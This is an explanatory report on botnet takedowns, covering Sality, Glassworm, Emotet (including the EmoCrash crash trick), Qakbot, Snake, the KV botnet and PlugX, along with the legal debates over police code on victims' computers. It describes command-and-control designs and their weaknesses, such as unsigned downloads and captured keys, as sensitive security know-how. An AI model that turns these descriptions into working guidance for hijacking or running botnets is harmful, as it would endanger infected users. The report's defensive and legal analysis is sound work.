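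Most infected machines sat behind firewalls or home routers, where CrowdStrike could not contact them. CrowdStrike waited for them to contact a sinkhole during a routine check, then removed the real peers from their lists. Rossow and colleagues had found no way to do this in 2012; they could spoil high-scoring entries only on bots that accepted incoming messages. CrowdStrike has not published the messages it used, so outsiders can't tell whether it found a new flaw or a better use of the old one.

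The bots also still had the last URL packs from before the operation, which together listed nine web addresses. The authorities took down these addresses at the same time to keep bots from downloading anything from them. The U.S. Department of Justice reported that American agencies seized Sality domains in the United States, while Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania acted against others hosted in Europe. Europol, the EU's police agency, said that the partners had held weekly calls beforehand and that its own work on Sality went back to 2017, according to the Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria takes part in global operation to disrupt Sality botnet* (2026).

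### Why the operator could not repair the protocol

Falliere had described the protocol in 2011, and researchers had tested an attack on it in 2012, so the operator had 14 years to fix the weaknesses. CrowdStrike attributes the lack of a fix to the way Sality spread. The protocol was part of the virus, which was inside millions of program files on disks, USB sticks and shared folders. A new version would have had to compete with the old one for the same files, which would have split the botnet into two incompatible networks.

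Version 4 supports this explanation. The operator released it around late 2010 to fix a serious flaw in version 3. Two years later, Rossow and colleagues found 95,809 addresses on the version 4 network and 912,090 on version 3. Version 4 was about a tenth the size of the version it should have replaced, and both were still running in 2026.

Sality's operator could perhaps have used the download function to install a new version on every machine that was online. But version 3 would have returned whenever somebody opened an old infected file, because the operator had no control over copies of the virus that were not running. Torpig's operators did not have this problem, because Mebroot could replace Torpig's modules on each machine.

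### What the takers could and could not do

CrowdStrike was able to observe the bots and isolate them from their operator. All the bots now contact its sinkholes, and Shadowserver passes the bots' addresses to internet providers and national response teams, which can notify the owners of the infected machines. Before the takeover, the operator could use the network at short notice. On February 25, 2022, the day after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, he sent the bots a program that flooded a Ukrainian web forum with traffic. After the takeover, he could no longer send them new programs this way.

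The team taking over the botnet could not write its own URL pack, because the bots check each pack's signature and CrowdStrike does not have the operator's private keys. Resending a recorded pack would not work either, because a bot installs only packs with a higher number than its current one. Version 4 bots could also pass whole programs directly to each other, but they checked the programs' signatures too.

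Version 3 once offered a way around this, because its bots checked the signature on the list of web addresses but not on the programs they downloaded from those addresses. Falliere warned that anybody who controlled one of the sites could replace the program and take over the botnet. In 2012 an anonymous author proposed using this flaw to send the bots a removal tool made by the antivirus company AVG, iTnews reported in *DIY satirical Sality takedown posted to Full Disclosure*.

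It is unclear whether the flaw still existed in 2026. CrowdStrike says the public keys in both versions verify "payload signatures", which could mean signatures on the programs or only on the lists. The authorities took down the web addresses but did not use them to send a removal tool.

Malware that Sality had already installed therefore stayed on the machines, and CrowdStrike warned that it remained active. For the previous eight years, Sality had mainly installed EggJagger, which waits until a victim copies a cryptocurrency address and replaces it with the operator's. CrowdStrike estimates that EggJagger stole at least $150,000. Swapping addresses does not appear to require new orders, so a victim on an isolated machine could still lose money.

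Sality may also continue to infect files. The versions that Falliere studied stopped doing so when their peer list was empty, because a new infection would have had no way to join the network. The sinkhole entry that lets defenders find an infected machine also keeps its peer list from being empty, so the virus may keep spreading from that machine. CrowdStrike has not said whether this happens.

*Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (Kapko, 2026) reports CrowdStrike's view that the botnet is irrecoverable. This view is best supported for machines behind firewalls, which the operator can't contact and which no longer have an address for him. But super peers accept incoming connections. By Falliere's description of the protocol, an operator who had kept their addresses could contact them one at a time and send each a newer signed pack. The super peers would run whatever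 he sent, though this would not restore the old network while the other bots contacted only sinkholes.

Rossow and colleagues also warned in 2013 that malware installed by Sality might have its own download function, which would give the operator a second route to the machine. The Record reports that the police made no arrests and that the operator might try to rebuild. He still has the private keys, so the isolation depends on CrowdStrike continuing to run its sinkholes and on owners cleaning their machines.

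### 15,000 machines and 11 million addresses

The published figures for Sality's size differ by a factor of more than 700. CrowdStrike says the botnet had over 15,000 infected machines when the company acted. Kapko writes that Sality infected more than 11 million devices during its 23 years. According to The Sofia Globe, Europol said that 11 million different internet addresses had been linked to the botnet and that up to one million machines were infected at its peak.

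The 15,000 is therefore the number of machines in the botnet at the end, while the 11 million is a running total of addresses. CircleID's *International Operation Disrupts Sality Botnet After More Than Two Decades* describes that total as covering the botnet's lifetime. Kapko's 11 million "devices" are almost certainly addresses, and the number of machines behind them must be much smaller, because one machine can use many addresses over the years.

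Older measurements support a peak of roughly a million, although they too mostly count addresses. Dainotti, King and colleagues traced a 12-day scan of the whole internet in February 2011 to about three million Sality addresses. The sensor in the 2013 study recorded about one million in a day. Kleissner's *SALITY* (2015) reported more than two million infections a day and estimated four million in total.

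If the peak was close to a million machines, the takeover captured about 1.5% of that number. The rest had left the botnet before August 2026, probably because owners had replaced or cleaned their computers. The takeover ended the operator's control, but it provides little evidence of how quickly the same method would have worked on a million machines in 2012.

### Glassworm's four channels

Glassworm's operators tried to avoid a single point of failure in another way. Their bots fetched orders from ordinary rented servers rather than from each other, and the operators published the servers' addresses through large public services that defenders could not easily shut down. In Leder and colleagues' terms, the command layer was central, and the addressing layer was spread over other people's networks.

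CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* (2026) dates the malware to at least early 2025. It infected software developers through fake extensions for their code editors and through malicious packages that ran while a developer was installing other software. The operators then used stolen passwords to put malicious code into more than 300 projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. Glassworm's bots had four channels:

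| Channel | What the bots found there | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Solana, a public blockchain | Server addresses in the memo fields of transactions | Nobody, once a transaction is on the blockchain |
| BitTorrent's distributed hash table | Configuration data under keys built into the malware | No single company or authority |
| Google Calendar | Parts of server addresses in the titles of events | Google |
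| Rented servers | The malicious programs | The hosting companies |

On May 26, 2026, at 14:00 UTC, CrowdStrike, Google and Shadowserver disrupted all four at once, for the same reason as with GameOver Zeus. If the defenders had taken only the servers, the operators could have rented new ones and published the addresses in a calendar event or a blockchain transaction. If the defenders had deleted only the calendar events, the bots would have found the same servers through the blockchain.

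CrowdStrike says infected machines can no longer receive instructions and now all contact an address the company runs. It has not explained how it cut each channel. The calendar and the servers are easy to cut off because Google controls the calendar and hosting companies control the servers. The blockchain records are permanent, as CrowdStrike acknowledges, but they do no harm as long as they lead only to servers that no longer work or that defenders control.

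A new record would be harder to deal with, because somebody who still has the operators' keys can presumably add another transaction with a new server address, and no defender can delete it. If the bots read the blockchain through a few companies' servers, those companies could refuse the requests, but a bot that could choose among many such servers would be much harder to cut off. BitTorrent's hash table raises a similar difficulty, because the malware contains the public keys under which the operators publish, and the operators presumably hold the matching private keys.

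Isolation also doesn't protect accounts whose passwords Glassworm had already stolen. An operator who lost every bot on May 26 could still use an unchanged password to log in to a developer's account and add malicious code to another project. Developers therefore had to replace their passwords and access keys as well as remove the malware.

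## Emotet, 2021: an uninstaller sent as a routine update

Emotet infected computers through spam, and its operators sold access to those computers to other criminals. In January 2021, police forces took over Emotet's servers and replaced the next update with their own program. Infected machines that fetched the program lost contact with the operators, and the program was set to remove Emotet three months later. In 2020, a security company had found a way to exploit a flaw in the malware to stop Emotet without touching its network.

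### EmoCrash

In early February 2020, Emotet's operators released a rewritten version. On each infected computer, it chose a file name to hide under and stored that name in the registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings. It labeled the entry with the serial number of the disk volume, so a defender could work out beforehand which entry Emotet would read.

James Quinn of the security company Binary Defense used this to build two defenses, described in *EmoCrash* (Quinn, 2020). The first, ready after about 37 hours, created the entry in advance and left it empty. Emotet then saved itself under the name ".exe", which Windows could not run, but the file stayed on the disk. The second, finished about 11 hours later, filled the entry with 832 bytes of data, more than Emotet had reserved memory for, so Emotet crashed before it could install itself. Each crash left two records in the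 Windows event log, which administrators could use to find the machines Emotet had reached.

Binary Defense began giving the script to other defenders on February 12. It made them agree not to publish the script, because the operators could have fixed the flaw with a single update. In April the operators changed the way Emotet installed itself, but the new version still read the old registry entry to look for earlier copies. EmoCrash kept working, although it now crashed Emotet after installation, just before Emotet contacted its server. On August 6 an update removed the code that read the entry, and EmoCrash stopped working. Quinn doesn't say whether the operators had heard of EmoCrash.

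Quinn counts 182 days of protection, but the operators sent no spam for most of that time. They stopped on February 7 and resumed on July 17, so new waves of spam went out during only 20 of those days. During the pause, EmoCrash helped several organizations find infections they already had. It raised none of the legal problems of the Kraken or Coreflood cases, because owners ran the script on their own machines. But it could protect only owners who had heard of it, and keeping it secret limited how many had.

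### A business with three tiers of servers

Emotet began in 2014 as malware that stole banking details. Its emails carried or linked to Word documents that looked like invoices, shipping notices or information about COVID-19. Macros (small programs) inside the documents installed Emotet if the recipient allowed them to run. Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) names the operators of TrickBot, which stole banking details, and Ryuk, which encrypted victims' files for ransom, among those who benefited from access to infected computers. One infection in 2017 disabled a North Carolina school district's network for about two weeks and caused more than $1.4 million in losses.

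In a sworn statement in the FBI's *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (2021), an agent describes three tiers of servers between the operators and the infected machines. Each bot carried a list of dozens of Tier 1 addresses and tried them in turn about every 15 minutes. Most Tier 1 servers were web servers that had been hacked, apparently without their owners' knowledge. They forwarded encrypted traffic to Tier 2 servers, which the operators rented. Tier 2 forwarded it to Tier 3, which held the control panels the operators used to send orders.

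With this design, defenders had no domain names to redirect. Linda Bertram, a prosecutor at Frankfurt's cybercrime office, described the network as based purely on IP addresses and constantly changing (Bertram (2022), in *Gefangen im Netz*). If the owner of a Tier 1 server cleaned it, the bots moved on to the next address.

The upper tiers were weaker. Arete's *Good Europol Hunting* notes that Emotet had no fallback channel, whereas TrickBot's operators could reach their bots through blockchain-based domain names that police cannot take over. Emotet's operators had backups of their servers, but a bot that lost every route to those servers had no other way to find them.

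### Replacing the update

The German investigation started with a server in Brazil that distributed malware for Emotet and had publicly readable log files. According to Bertram, the logs led to a server in Germany, which investigators put under surveillance. That server yielded no useful leads, but the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) found better ones by analyzing the malware, and investigators then monitored many more servers. Britain's National Crime Agency told reporters that it had worked with other countries for nearly two years to map the network, according to ITPro's *Europol takes down 'dangerous' Emotet botnet*.

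On January 26, 2021, authorities in eight countries together seized servers, searched a suspect's property in Ukraine and took control of a network of several hundred machines. The Dutch part of the operation relied on what Bertram calls "legal hacking" under a new law, presumably the one that took effect in 2019. A researcher who took part told WIRED that the team also found the operators' backups and "took all of them" (quoted in ASIS International's *Global Law Enforcement Effort Takes Down EMOTET*, 2021).

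Police could have switched the servers off, which would have isolated the bots and left Emotet running on them. Instead, on or about the same day, officers outside the United States replaced the Emotet program on one of the servers with a file of their own. The FBI affidavit explains what happened next:

1. An infected computer that was switched on contacted Emotet's servers as usual.
2. It downloaded the police file during an update that the operators had already scheduled.
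3. The file replaced the bot's list of Tier 1 servers with a list of police servers, and its encryption keys with new ones.
4. From then on the bot contacted only the police servers, which recorded its address and forwarded nothing.

The bots accepted the file because, like a genuine update, it was stored where the operators' program had been and came through the operators' encrypted channel. The FBI does not say whether Emotet's updates also needed a digital signature. If they did, the police must have had the private key, a captured system that signed files, or a way around the check. Otherwise, control of the update server was enough. Aisuru's operators used a similar method on legitimate software four years later, when they broke into Totolink's update server.

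Changing the keys and the server list also made the capture hard to undo. Even if the operators had regained a Tier 1 server, updated bots would not have contacted it. The operators also could not send those bots a new update, as Torpig's operators had done, because the police had taken over the update channel.

The method still depended on each bot asking for the update. Security teams normally block the addresses of known command servers, but AUSCERT (2021), an Australian incident response team, warned that doing so could now hinder the police operation. A company that blocked Emotet's servers would also block the file that neutralized the malware.

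### Why Emotet stayed until April 25

Soon after the takedown, a researcher noticed that the new file contained code to remove Emotet on a fixed date. Hasherezade and Segura (2021), of the security company Malwarebytes, analyzed the file, a Windows program library named EmotetLoader.dll. It checked the computer's clock repeatedly and ran the removal routine once the date had passed. Before then, it loaded a component that looked much like ordinary Emotet but contacted a police server.

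The deadline was April 25, 89 days after the police began sending the file. The first reports gave it as March 25, but the code numbered months from 0, so its month value of 3 meant April.

The BKA said it delayed the removal because it needed to identify the affected systems, both to secure evidence and so that their users could clean them completely. SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* quotes this explanation from a January 27 press release. Once the file had removed Emotet from a machine, that machine would no longer contact the police servers, so immediate removal would have ended the collection of addresses almost as soon as it began.

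Hasherezade and Segura suggest that the delay was also meant to give administrators time to check their computers for other infections. Emotet was mainly used to install other malware, so an active copy was a sign that something worse might be on the same network. Removing it on the first day could have erased that sign before some owners had heard from their internet providers.

Waiting had a drawback too, because for three months the police kept software running on computers whose owners had not agreed to it. But this software needed less upkeep than Coreflood's stop command, which the FBI had to repeat at every restart. The Emotet file already contained the removal date and routine, so it could remove the malware even if the police servers went offline.

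### What the file left behind

At the deadline, the file deleted the Windows service and the registry entry that started Emotet, and ended its own process. It also tried to move itself to a temporary folder, but Hasherezade and Segura found that this failed. Bertram adds that the operators' original program stayed on the computer in quarantine. On April 16, the BKA had published a signature administrators could use to search for leftover files.

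On April 25, the uninstaller removed Emotet as planned from an infected test machine that Malwarebytes had kept, according to a report carried by Vulners (2021). Security Affairs' *Bye Bye Emotet, law enforcement pushed the uninstall code via the botnet* also reported that all of Emotet's command servers were offline. This is weaker evidence that the uninstaller worked, because police had seized the network in January and the servers would have been offline either way.

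Other malware left on infected computers was a more serious problem. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* warned that the police file did not affect programs that Emotet had already installed. If a criminal group had bought access to a company in December 2020 and installed its own malware, the group could still control that malware through its own servers after April 25.

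The file also could not recover stolen passwords. Dutch police found a database of email addresses, usernames and passwords that Emotet had stolen, and set up a website where people could check whether their address was in it. The police also passed the addresses of infected machines to national response teams, so that internet providers could tell the affected customers.

No patch could have prevented every reinfection, because Emotet infected computers in various ways, including through documents whose macros people allowed to run. An uninstaller also could not take away the operators' skills or customers, and Emotet returned in November 2021, according to the malware catalog Malpedia.

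### 50,000 systems or 1.6 million

Published figures for the operation range from about 2,000 computers to 1.6 million, because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 million | Internet addresses worldwide that contacted Emotet's servers | April 1, 2020, to January 22, 2021 |
| More than 45,000 | The part of that total located in the United States | The same |
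| About 1 million | Infected machines, according to press reports | Not stated |
| More than 50,000 | Systems worldwide redirected to police servers | From January 26, 2021; published April 16 |
| About 2,000 | American computers that received the police file | January 26 to February 19, 2021 |

The largest figure, 1.6 million, comes from records on the upper-tier servers. The FBI calls these "computers", but investigators had identified them by their internet addresses. Counting addresses over almost ten months probably overstates the number of machines, as it did for Torpig in ten days. Some owners had also cleaned or replaced their machines before the police acted. CPO Magazine's *Emotet Malware Taken Down By Global Law Enforcement Effort* nevertheless said in its headline that the cleanup had gone out to 1.6 million devices.

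The figure of one million is harder to trace. SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation* (2021) gives it first as the approximate size of the botnet and then as the number of computers removing Emotet, and cites no source for either. WaterISAC's *Emotet Effectively Exhausted* (2021), a notice for water utilities, repeats it as the number of infections remaining in April.

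The BKA's figure is the best guide to how many machines the operation reached, because it counts systems that connected to police servers after the swap. The figure is about 3% of the 1.6 million addresses. The American figures give a similar proportion, a little over 4% (2,000 of 45,000). The uninstaller therefore probably ran on tens of thousands of computers, and the police published no evidence that it ran on a million.

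The police did not necessarily miss the other 97%, since many of those addresses must have belonged to machines that were already clean or that the police had counted under another address. But the FBI asked for its fourth warrant on February 22 because thousands of American computers known to have been infected since April 2020 had still not received the file.

### German code on foreign computers

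News reports disagreed at first about which police force had sent the file. SecurityWeek credited the Dutch police, but a Europol spokesperson confirmed to SearchSecurity that the BKA had led the action. The sender's identity mattered because the file ran on computers in many countries, and German law gave the BKA no authority over most of them.

The prosecutors had obtained an order from a local court in Gießen. Bertram describes it as a "hybrid" that combined seizure with the use of technical means and extended to systems discovered later. Sven Herpig of the Berlin think tank interface doubted in *Active Cyber Defense Operations* (2021) that such an order was enough. The government had justified the operation as collecting evidence for a prosecution, which the BKA was allowed to do. Herpig argued that disabling the malware went further and amounted to an emergency response to cybercrime,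 which the BKA had no power to carry out.

The deletion on April 25 strengthens his argument. Redirecting the bots for three months gave the BKA evidence, but removing Emotet from them produced none and stopped its collection. The removal makes more sense as protection for the victims, which was the purpose that lacked a clear legal basis.

Herpig's second objection was about the more than 53,000 systems worldwide that received the German file. The government did not disclose whether every affected country had agreed beforehand. Herpig thought the BKA should have concentrated on computers in Germany and shared its tools and access with allied police forces, so that each could act in its own country. This would have respected jurisdiction better but left victims unprotected wherever the local police were slow or unwilling to act.

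He also criticized the lack of warning. Owners heard about the operation only afterward, through their internet providers. Unlike Coreflood's victims, they could not opt out. The file sent back each computer's address, name and list of running programs, although the police later turned this function off. The FBI told the court that the file collected no "content" from infected computers. That may be correct if "content" means messages and documents, but a list of running programs reveals something about how a person uses a computer.

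Herpig accepted that the operation was in the public interest, that the BKA had used a company with detailed knowledge of Emotet, and that serious side effects were unlikely. He still concluded that it was "unlikely" to have been a responsible one, mainly because of the uncertain legal basis and the secrecy about which countries had agreed.

American officials distanced themselves from the swap, stressing in the FBI affidavit that "foreign law enforcement agents, not FBI agents" had replaced the file, on a server outside the United States. The bureau still applied for warrants under Rule 41(b)(6)(B), "out of an abundance of caution", in case a court decided that the FBI and the foreign officers were in a joint venture. American limits on searches could then have applied to the foreign officers' work as well.

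The fourth warrant allowed distribution of the file for 14 days from February 22. The affidavit explains that the file would cut computers off from the botnet, but doesn't mention that it might later uninstall Emotet. WaterISAC noted that it was unclear whether the April removal covered American machines. If those machines received the same file as the others, Emotet was removed from them about seven weeks after the 14 days ended, on the basis of an application that hadn't mentioned removal.

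In June 2026 the German government proposed a bill to settle the question of police powers. The *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit* (Bundesregierung, 2026), a bill to strengthen cybersecurity, would let the BKA and the Federal Police read, delete or alter data connected with an attack on a computer system. The Federal Police would need a court order to collect data from private systems without consent, except in emergencies, and the application would have to identify each connection or device. That would be difficult in a case like Emotet, where police learned which machines were still active only when they requested the update.

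Herpig urged the government to choose the least intrusive measure that would work. In a statement on the plans, he gave the example of a "walled garden" as an alternative to secretly entering the victim's computer. In a walled garden, an internet provider restricts an infected customer's connection. This would stop the bot from reaching its operator without running police code on the machine, but the owner would still have to remove the malware.

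## Qakbot, 2023, and other court-ordered removals up to 2026

When German police replaced Emotet's update in 2021, the FBI stressed that foreign officers had done it. In 2023, the FBI itself wrote the replacement files for Qakbot, a botnet whose operators charged other criminals for access to infected Windows computers. American courts also approved the removal of malware run by Russian and Chinese state hackers. The authorities had to capture the operators' keys before they could remove Qakbot, but for PlugX they needed only a single internet address.

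### Victims' computers as relays

An FBI agent described the Qakbot plan in an affidavit of August 21, 2023, which the Justice Department (2023) later published in redacted form. Qakbot spread through spam with malicious attachments or links, and ransomware groups such as Conti, REvil and Black Basta used it to get into their victims' networks. Like Emotet, it had three tiers of servers between the operators and the bots. To create the first tier, Qakbot's operators installed an extra "supernode" module on some of the bots, which made them forward traffic for others.

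| Machines | Who supplied them | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bots | Victims | Contacted Tier 1 for orders every one to four minutes |
| Tier 1 | Victims whose computers had the supernode module | Forwarded encrypted traffic between the bots and Tier 2 |
| Tier 2 | The operators, who rented servers outside the United States | Forwarded traffic between Tier 1 and Tier 3 |
| Tier 3 | The operators, who rented a server outside the United States | Sent the orders |

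Each bot had a list of 10 to 20 Tier 1 addresses, which it tried in order. These addresses belonged to relays on victims' computers, so the operators paid nothing for them, and a defender who blocked one relay blocked only one computer. But the relays ran Qakbot and accepted its commands, so anyone who could command the bots could also take over the outer layer of the control system.

### Keys from the operators' own computers

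The FBI got the encryption keys and its other knowledge of the botnet by gaining access to much of Qakbot's infrastructure, including computers its administrators used. The affidavit does not explain how the FBI gained this access.

Some of the keys were also in every copy of the malware. The affidavit mentions only encryption keys and does not state whether the bots checked a digital signature. If they did, an administrator's computer is one of the few places where the FBI could have found the private key.

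The administrators' computers also held financial records. Between October 2021 and April 2023, the administrators received fees linked to about $58 million in ransoms. In one case, a company paid about $100,000 in Bitcoin after a Conti attack, and about $48,000 went to an address a Qakbot administrator provided. If that was Qakbot's share, its operators earned nearly half of the ransom for providing access to the company's network.

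### How the FBI locked the operators out

The FBI began with the Tier 1 relays. From a computer it controlled, it used Qakbot's own commands and keys to instruct each relay to download a new supernode module. The FBI's module contained a different encryption key, so the operators could no longer communicate with the relay. The FBI then sent a second command, which made the relay forward its traffic to an FBI server instead of to Tier 2.

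Because the FBI changed the key before redirecting the relays, only the FBI could give them further instructions. If it had left the old key in place, the operators could have used it to redirect the relays back.

The ordinary bots needed no change at this stage. They kept contacting the addresses on their lists, but the FBI server now received their messages and forwarded nothing. The FBI could cut off Qakbot's bots by changing only the relays, whereas the police who took over Emotet had to replace the server list on every bot. However, a bot that tried its whole list might still have reached the operators through a relay the FBI had missed. Removing the malware from the bots eliminated that risk.

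### The shutdown on August 25

The removal began on August 25, 2023. When a bot contacted the FBI server for commands, the server instructed it to download a second file, called the Qakbot Uninstaller in the affidavit. Because bots connected every few minutes, most infected computers that were switched on could have received the file soon after the FBI redirected their relays.

The file was a small program that made Qakbot shut itself down. The program sent the command through an internal channel that Qakbot's processes used to pass messages to each other on the same computer.

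Coreflood needed a new stop command after every restart, but Qakbot needed only one. To hide, Qakbot deleted its entry from Windows' list of startup programs while it was running, then restored the entry before the computer shut down. Once the FBI's program had stopped it, Qakbot could not restore the entry, so it did not run when the computer was next switched on.

The Record reported that officials described the file as an "update" that removed Qakbot from a device's memory. That is consistent with this method, which did not require the FBI to find and delete every Qakbot file on the disk. The FBI told the court that it had tested both of its files extensively and reviewed their source code for possible harm to other software. It also said the uninstaller would not remove ransomware or password stealers that Qakbot had already delivered.

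The FBI had less reason than the German police to delay the removal, because it had been identifying infected addresses since September 2022 and its server recorded each bot's address again during the removal. But it asked the court for permission to delay notifying the owners for up to 30 days afterward. So an owner might have learned of the infection only after Qakbot, the clearest sign that other malware might be present, had stopped running.

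The Qakbot warrant was less explicit about removing the malware than the plan was. It listed keys, server lists, addresses and routing information as the things to seize, and it allowed changes to the computers only as the affidavit described. The warrants for Snake and the KV botnet expressly authorized overwriting or deleting the malware.

### 700,000 infected computers and $8.6 million

The Justice Department's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* announced that Qakbot had infected more than 700,000 computers. The affidavit shows that this was a cumulative count. Between September 2022 and June 15, 2023, the FBI identified the internet addresses of about 700,000 computers with an active infection. About 200,000 of them appeared to be in the United States and still infected.

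Far fewer than 700,000 computers were cleaned. Krebs on Security (2023) reported on August 29 that the operation had removed Qakbot from tens of thousands of Windows computers. More may have been cleaned later, since the warrant ran for 14 days, but the uninstaller could reach only computers that were still infected and went online during that time.

The authorities also seized more than $8.6 million in cryptocurrency, which required separate court approval. In its *Application and Affidavit for a Seizure Warrant* (2023), the Justice Department requested permission to move the contents of 20 wallets to ones the government controlled. Victims could apply for a share of the money, according to The Record.

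France, Germany, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, Romania and Latvia took part, and Latvian authorities took down servers on the day the removal began. The operation took control of the keys, then the control channel, and finally the malware on each machine that made contact, but it did not capture the people behind Qakbot. An FBI official quoted by the Justice Department said that the man charged as Qakbot's leader had continued supplying malware to ransomware gangs by other methods.

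### Snake and its authentication codes

Three months before the Qakbot operation, the FBI acted against Snake, a spying program that belonged to Turla, the Russian group that had taken over other spies' servers. In *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41*, FBI agent Taylor Forry told the court that Russia's FSB began developing Snake in late 2003. Turla used it sparingly to avoid discovery. The FBI knew of hundreds of infected computers in at least 50 countries, far fewer than criminal botnets usually infect.

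These computers formed a peer-to-peer network. Most only relayed traffic, so documents stolen from a NATO government could travel to Russia through an unsuspecting company's computer in the United States.

Snake could receive messages without opening its own port. It ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it examined the first data packet sent over each new connection. If the packet contained the authentication code for that copy of Snake, Snake took over the connection. Otherwise, it passed the data to the intended program. The same port could therefore carry both web traffic and commands to Snake, and a firewall looking for traffic on unusual ports would not detect the commands.

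Each copy stored its codes and keys in a file that also listed the addresses of other infected computers, usually four and at most ten, so investigators could use one infected computer to find others. In about 2016 the FBI found an address in one such file that belonged to an organization in San Jose, which agreed to let agents monitor its infected computers. Traffic from those computers led agents to computers in Syracuse, New York, and traffic from there led them to a server in Oregon.

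Not every lead worked out. One victim let the FBI scan its computers but not monitor them, and another refused to cooperate. A third had gone out of business and thrown the infected computer away.

The FBI wrote a program called PERSEUS that communicated in Snake's protocol, and first used it to test whether computers were infected. PERSEUS sent a suspected computer the right code and the start of a Snake exchange. An uninfected web server would treat this as an ordinary request and return a page, whereas Snake would send a response unique to it.

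PERSEUS could also complete the exchange and send commands as if it were Turla. Snake had built-in commands for changing its settings and files, and the FBI found a way to use some of them to stop the program and overwrite parts it needed to run. In tests, the rest of the computer kept working normally.

Snake accepted these commands because its codes and keys showed only that the sender knew certain secrets, which were stored on infected computers. Turla had added another layer of encryption so that only the intended computer could read a command, but the FBI could still write commands.

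The FBI took keys, as it later did with Qakbot, but this time from individual copies of the malware, because there was no central server to redirect and no single code worked everywhere. The warrant covered only eight computers in five judicial districts, the minimum number of districts for a single warrant under Rule 41(b)(6)(B).

The FBI set the operation for about May 8, 2023, and arranged for foreign governments to act against infected computers in their own countries at the same time. Herpig had recommended a similar approach after Emotet. Forry explained that if the FBI disabled one copy early, Turla could use the others to study the operation and improve Snake's defenses.

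Removing Snake still left Turla with the passwords it had already stolen. Snake often came with a keylogger, which recorded what the victim typed. Turla could use the stolen passwords to return to a cleaned computer and reinstall Snake, so a lasting cleanup depended on owners changing their passwords after the FBI notified them. Forry wrote that the FBI had seen Snake stay on some machines despite the owners' attempts to remove it.

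### The KV botnet and the restart problem

Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, hid the origin of its attacks on critical infrastructure by routing its traffic through the KV botnet, a network of hacked routers in American homes and small offices. The attacks then appeared to come from the victim's own area. The Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)*, which a judge in Houston approved on December 6, 2023, reports that the FBI had found hundreds of infected routers. Most were Cisco and NetGear models too old to receive security fixes from their manufacturers.

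The FBI used the botnet's own commands to find the routers. It sent a request that only infected devices would answer, and each reply listed the addresses and port numbers that the router used to communicate with the rest of the botnet. Another command then deleted the malware.

The hackers could break into the same router again after the FBI deleted the malware, so the FBI also changed some settings. It blocked incoming traffic on ports that only the KV malware used, and outgoing traffic to the computers that controlled the botnet. It made any remaining malware communicate only with itself. It also stopped an encrypted tunnel that the hackers could use to enter the router directly.

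These protections lasted only until the router restarted, as the Department of Justice acknowledged in the warrant papers. The malware did not survive a restart either, so restarting did not bring the infection back. But as with Mirai, it left the router as easy to infect as before. If a power cut restarted the router overnight, the owner might not notice that the protections were gone.

The FBI had presented this as an advantage, telling the court that its steps were "limited" and "reversible". An owner who objected could undo them by restarting the router. A permanent change would have protected the router for longer, but it would have been more intrusive and made mistakes harder to correct. The department also emphasized that the FBI was not installing any software.

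Devices whose manufacturers had stopped issuing updates could not receive an automatic fix like Deutsche Telekom's, so the only reliable fix was to buy a new router. The hackers later tried to rebuild the botnet.

In this case the FBI took control of the infected routers by sending commands straight to them, rather than taking over a central server. The published parts of the affidavit do not mention any keys. The effect was brief, although the warrant allowed agents to repeat the commands for 14 days if a router became infected again.

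Secrecy mattered when a botnet's operators could respond to a takeover. In 2024 the FBI disrupted a larger Chinese botnet of more than 200,000 routers, cameras and other devices, run by the group Flax Typhoon. The Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet* reports that the hackers tried to stop the operation and failed.

### PlugX and the $7 address

PlugX required the least effort to capture, because its operators had apparently abandoned it. Hackers had used versions of this spying program for more than 15 years. Around 2020, a Chinese state-sponsored group known as Mustang Panda made a version that spread by itself on USB sticks. An infected stick appeared to contain only a shortcut. Clicking on it opened the user's files as expected but also copied PlugX to the computer, which then infected any other stick plugged into it.

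Aimé and Meslay (2024), in *Unplugging PlugX*, describe how they captured the PlugX worm's botnet for the French security company Sekoia. The malware contacted a fixed IP address for commands, but in September 2023 no server was responding there. Sekoia took over the address for $7. SecurityWeek reports Sekoia's theory that the operators abandoned the server because the worm had spread too widely for them to manage.

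The researchers expected a few thousand victims but received about 1,000 requests a second. In six months, more than 2.5 million addresses in over 170 countries contacted the sinkhole. Only 90,000 to 100,000 addresses made contact on a typical day, and Aimé and Meslay described PlugX as "essentially a small botnet", though SecurityWeek reported 2.5 million infected hosts. Changing addresses probably account for much of the difference between the daily and six-month counts, as they did with Torpig.

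Holding the address also let Sekoia command the bots. PlugX encrypted its messages with a two-part symmetric key. Every copy of the malware contained the first part, and the server supplied the second. Whoever controlled the server therefore knew the whole key, and PlugX did not check signatures, so it could not distinguish Sekoia from Mustang Panda. Aimé and Meslay warned that anyone who took over the address, or could intercept traffic to it, could send the infected computers any command.

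They developed two ways to remove PlugX:

- PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself. Sekoia could trigger it with a single reply, and the same reply worked on every infected computer. It did nothing about infected USB sticks.
- Six replies could make PlugX save and run a cleaning program, which also removed the malware from a USB stick and moved the owner's files back to their usual place. This worked only if the stick was plugged in at that moment.

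Aimé and Meslay considered the second method very intrusive because it rearranged folders and deleted data on somebody else's USB stick. The first was safer, but an owner who later clicked the shortcut on an old stick would infect the computer again. Neither method could reach computers that were never online, and this version of PlugX could copy files from such computers onto USB sticks.

Sekoia left the decision to national authorities. It built a website where each country could choose which of its networks to clean, and the sinkhole then sent a removal command only to computers in those networks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese PlugX Malware Deleted in Global Law Enforcement Operation* reports that ten countries carried out removals in 2024, sending 59,475 cleaning payloads to 5,539 addresses. That is nearly 11 per address, which may be because several infected computers shared an address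 or because some caught PlugX again from a USB stick.

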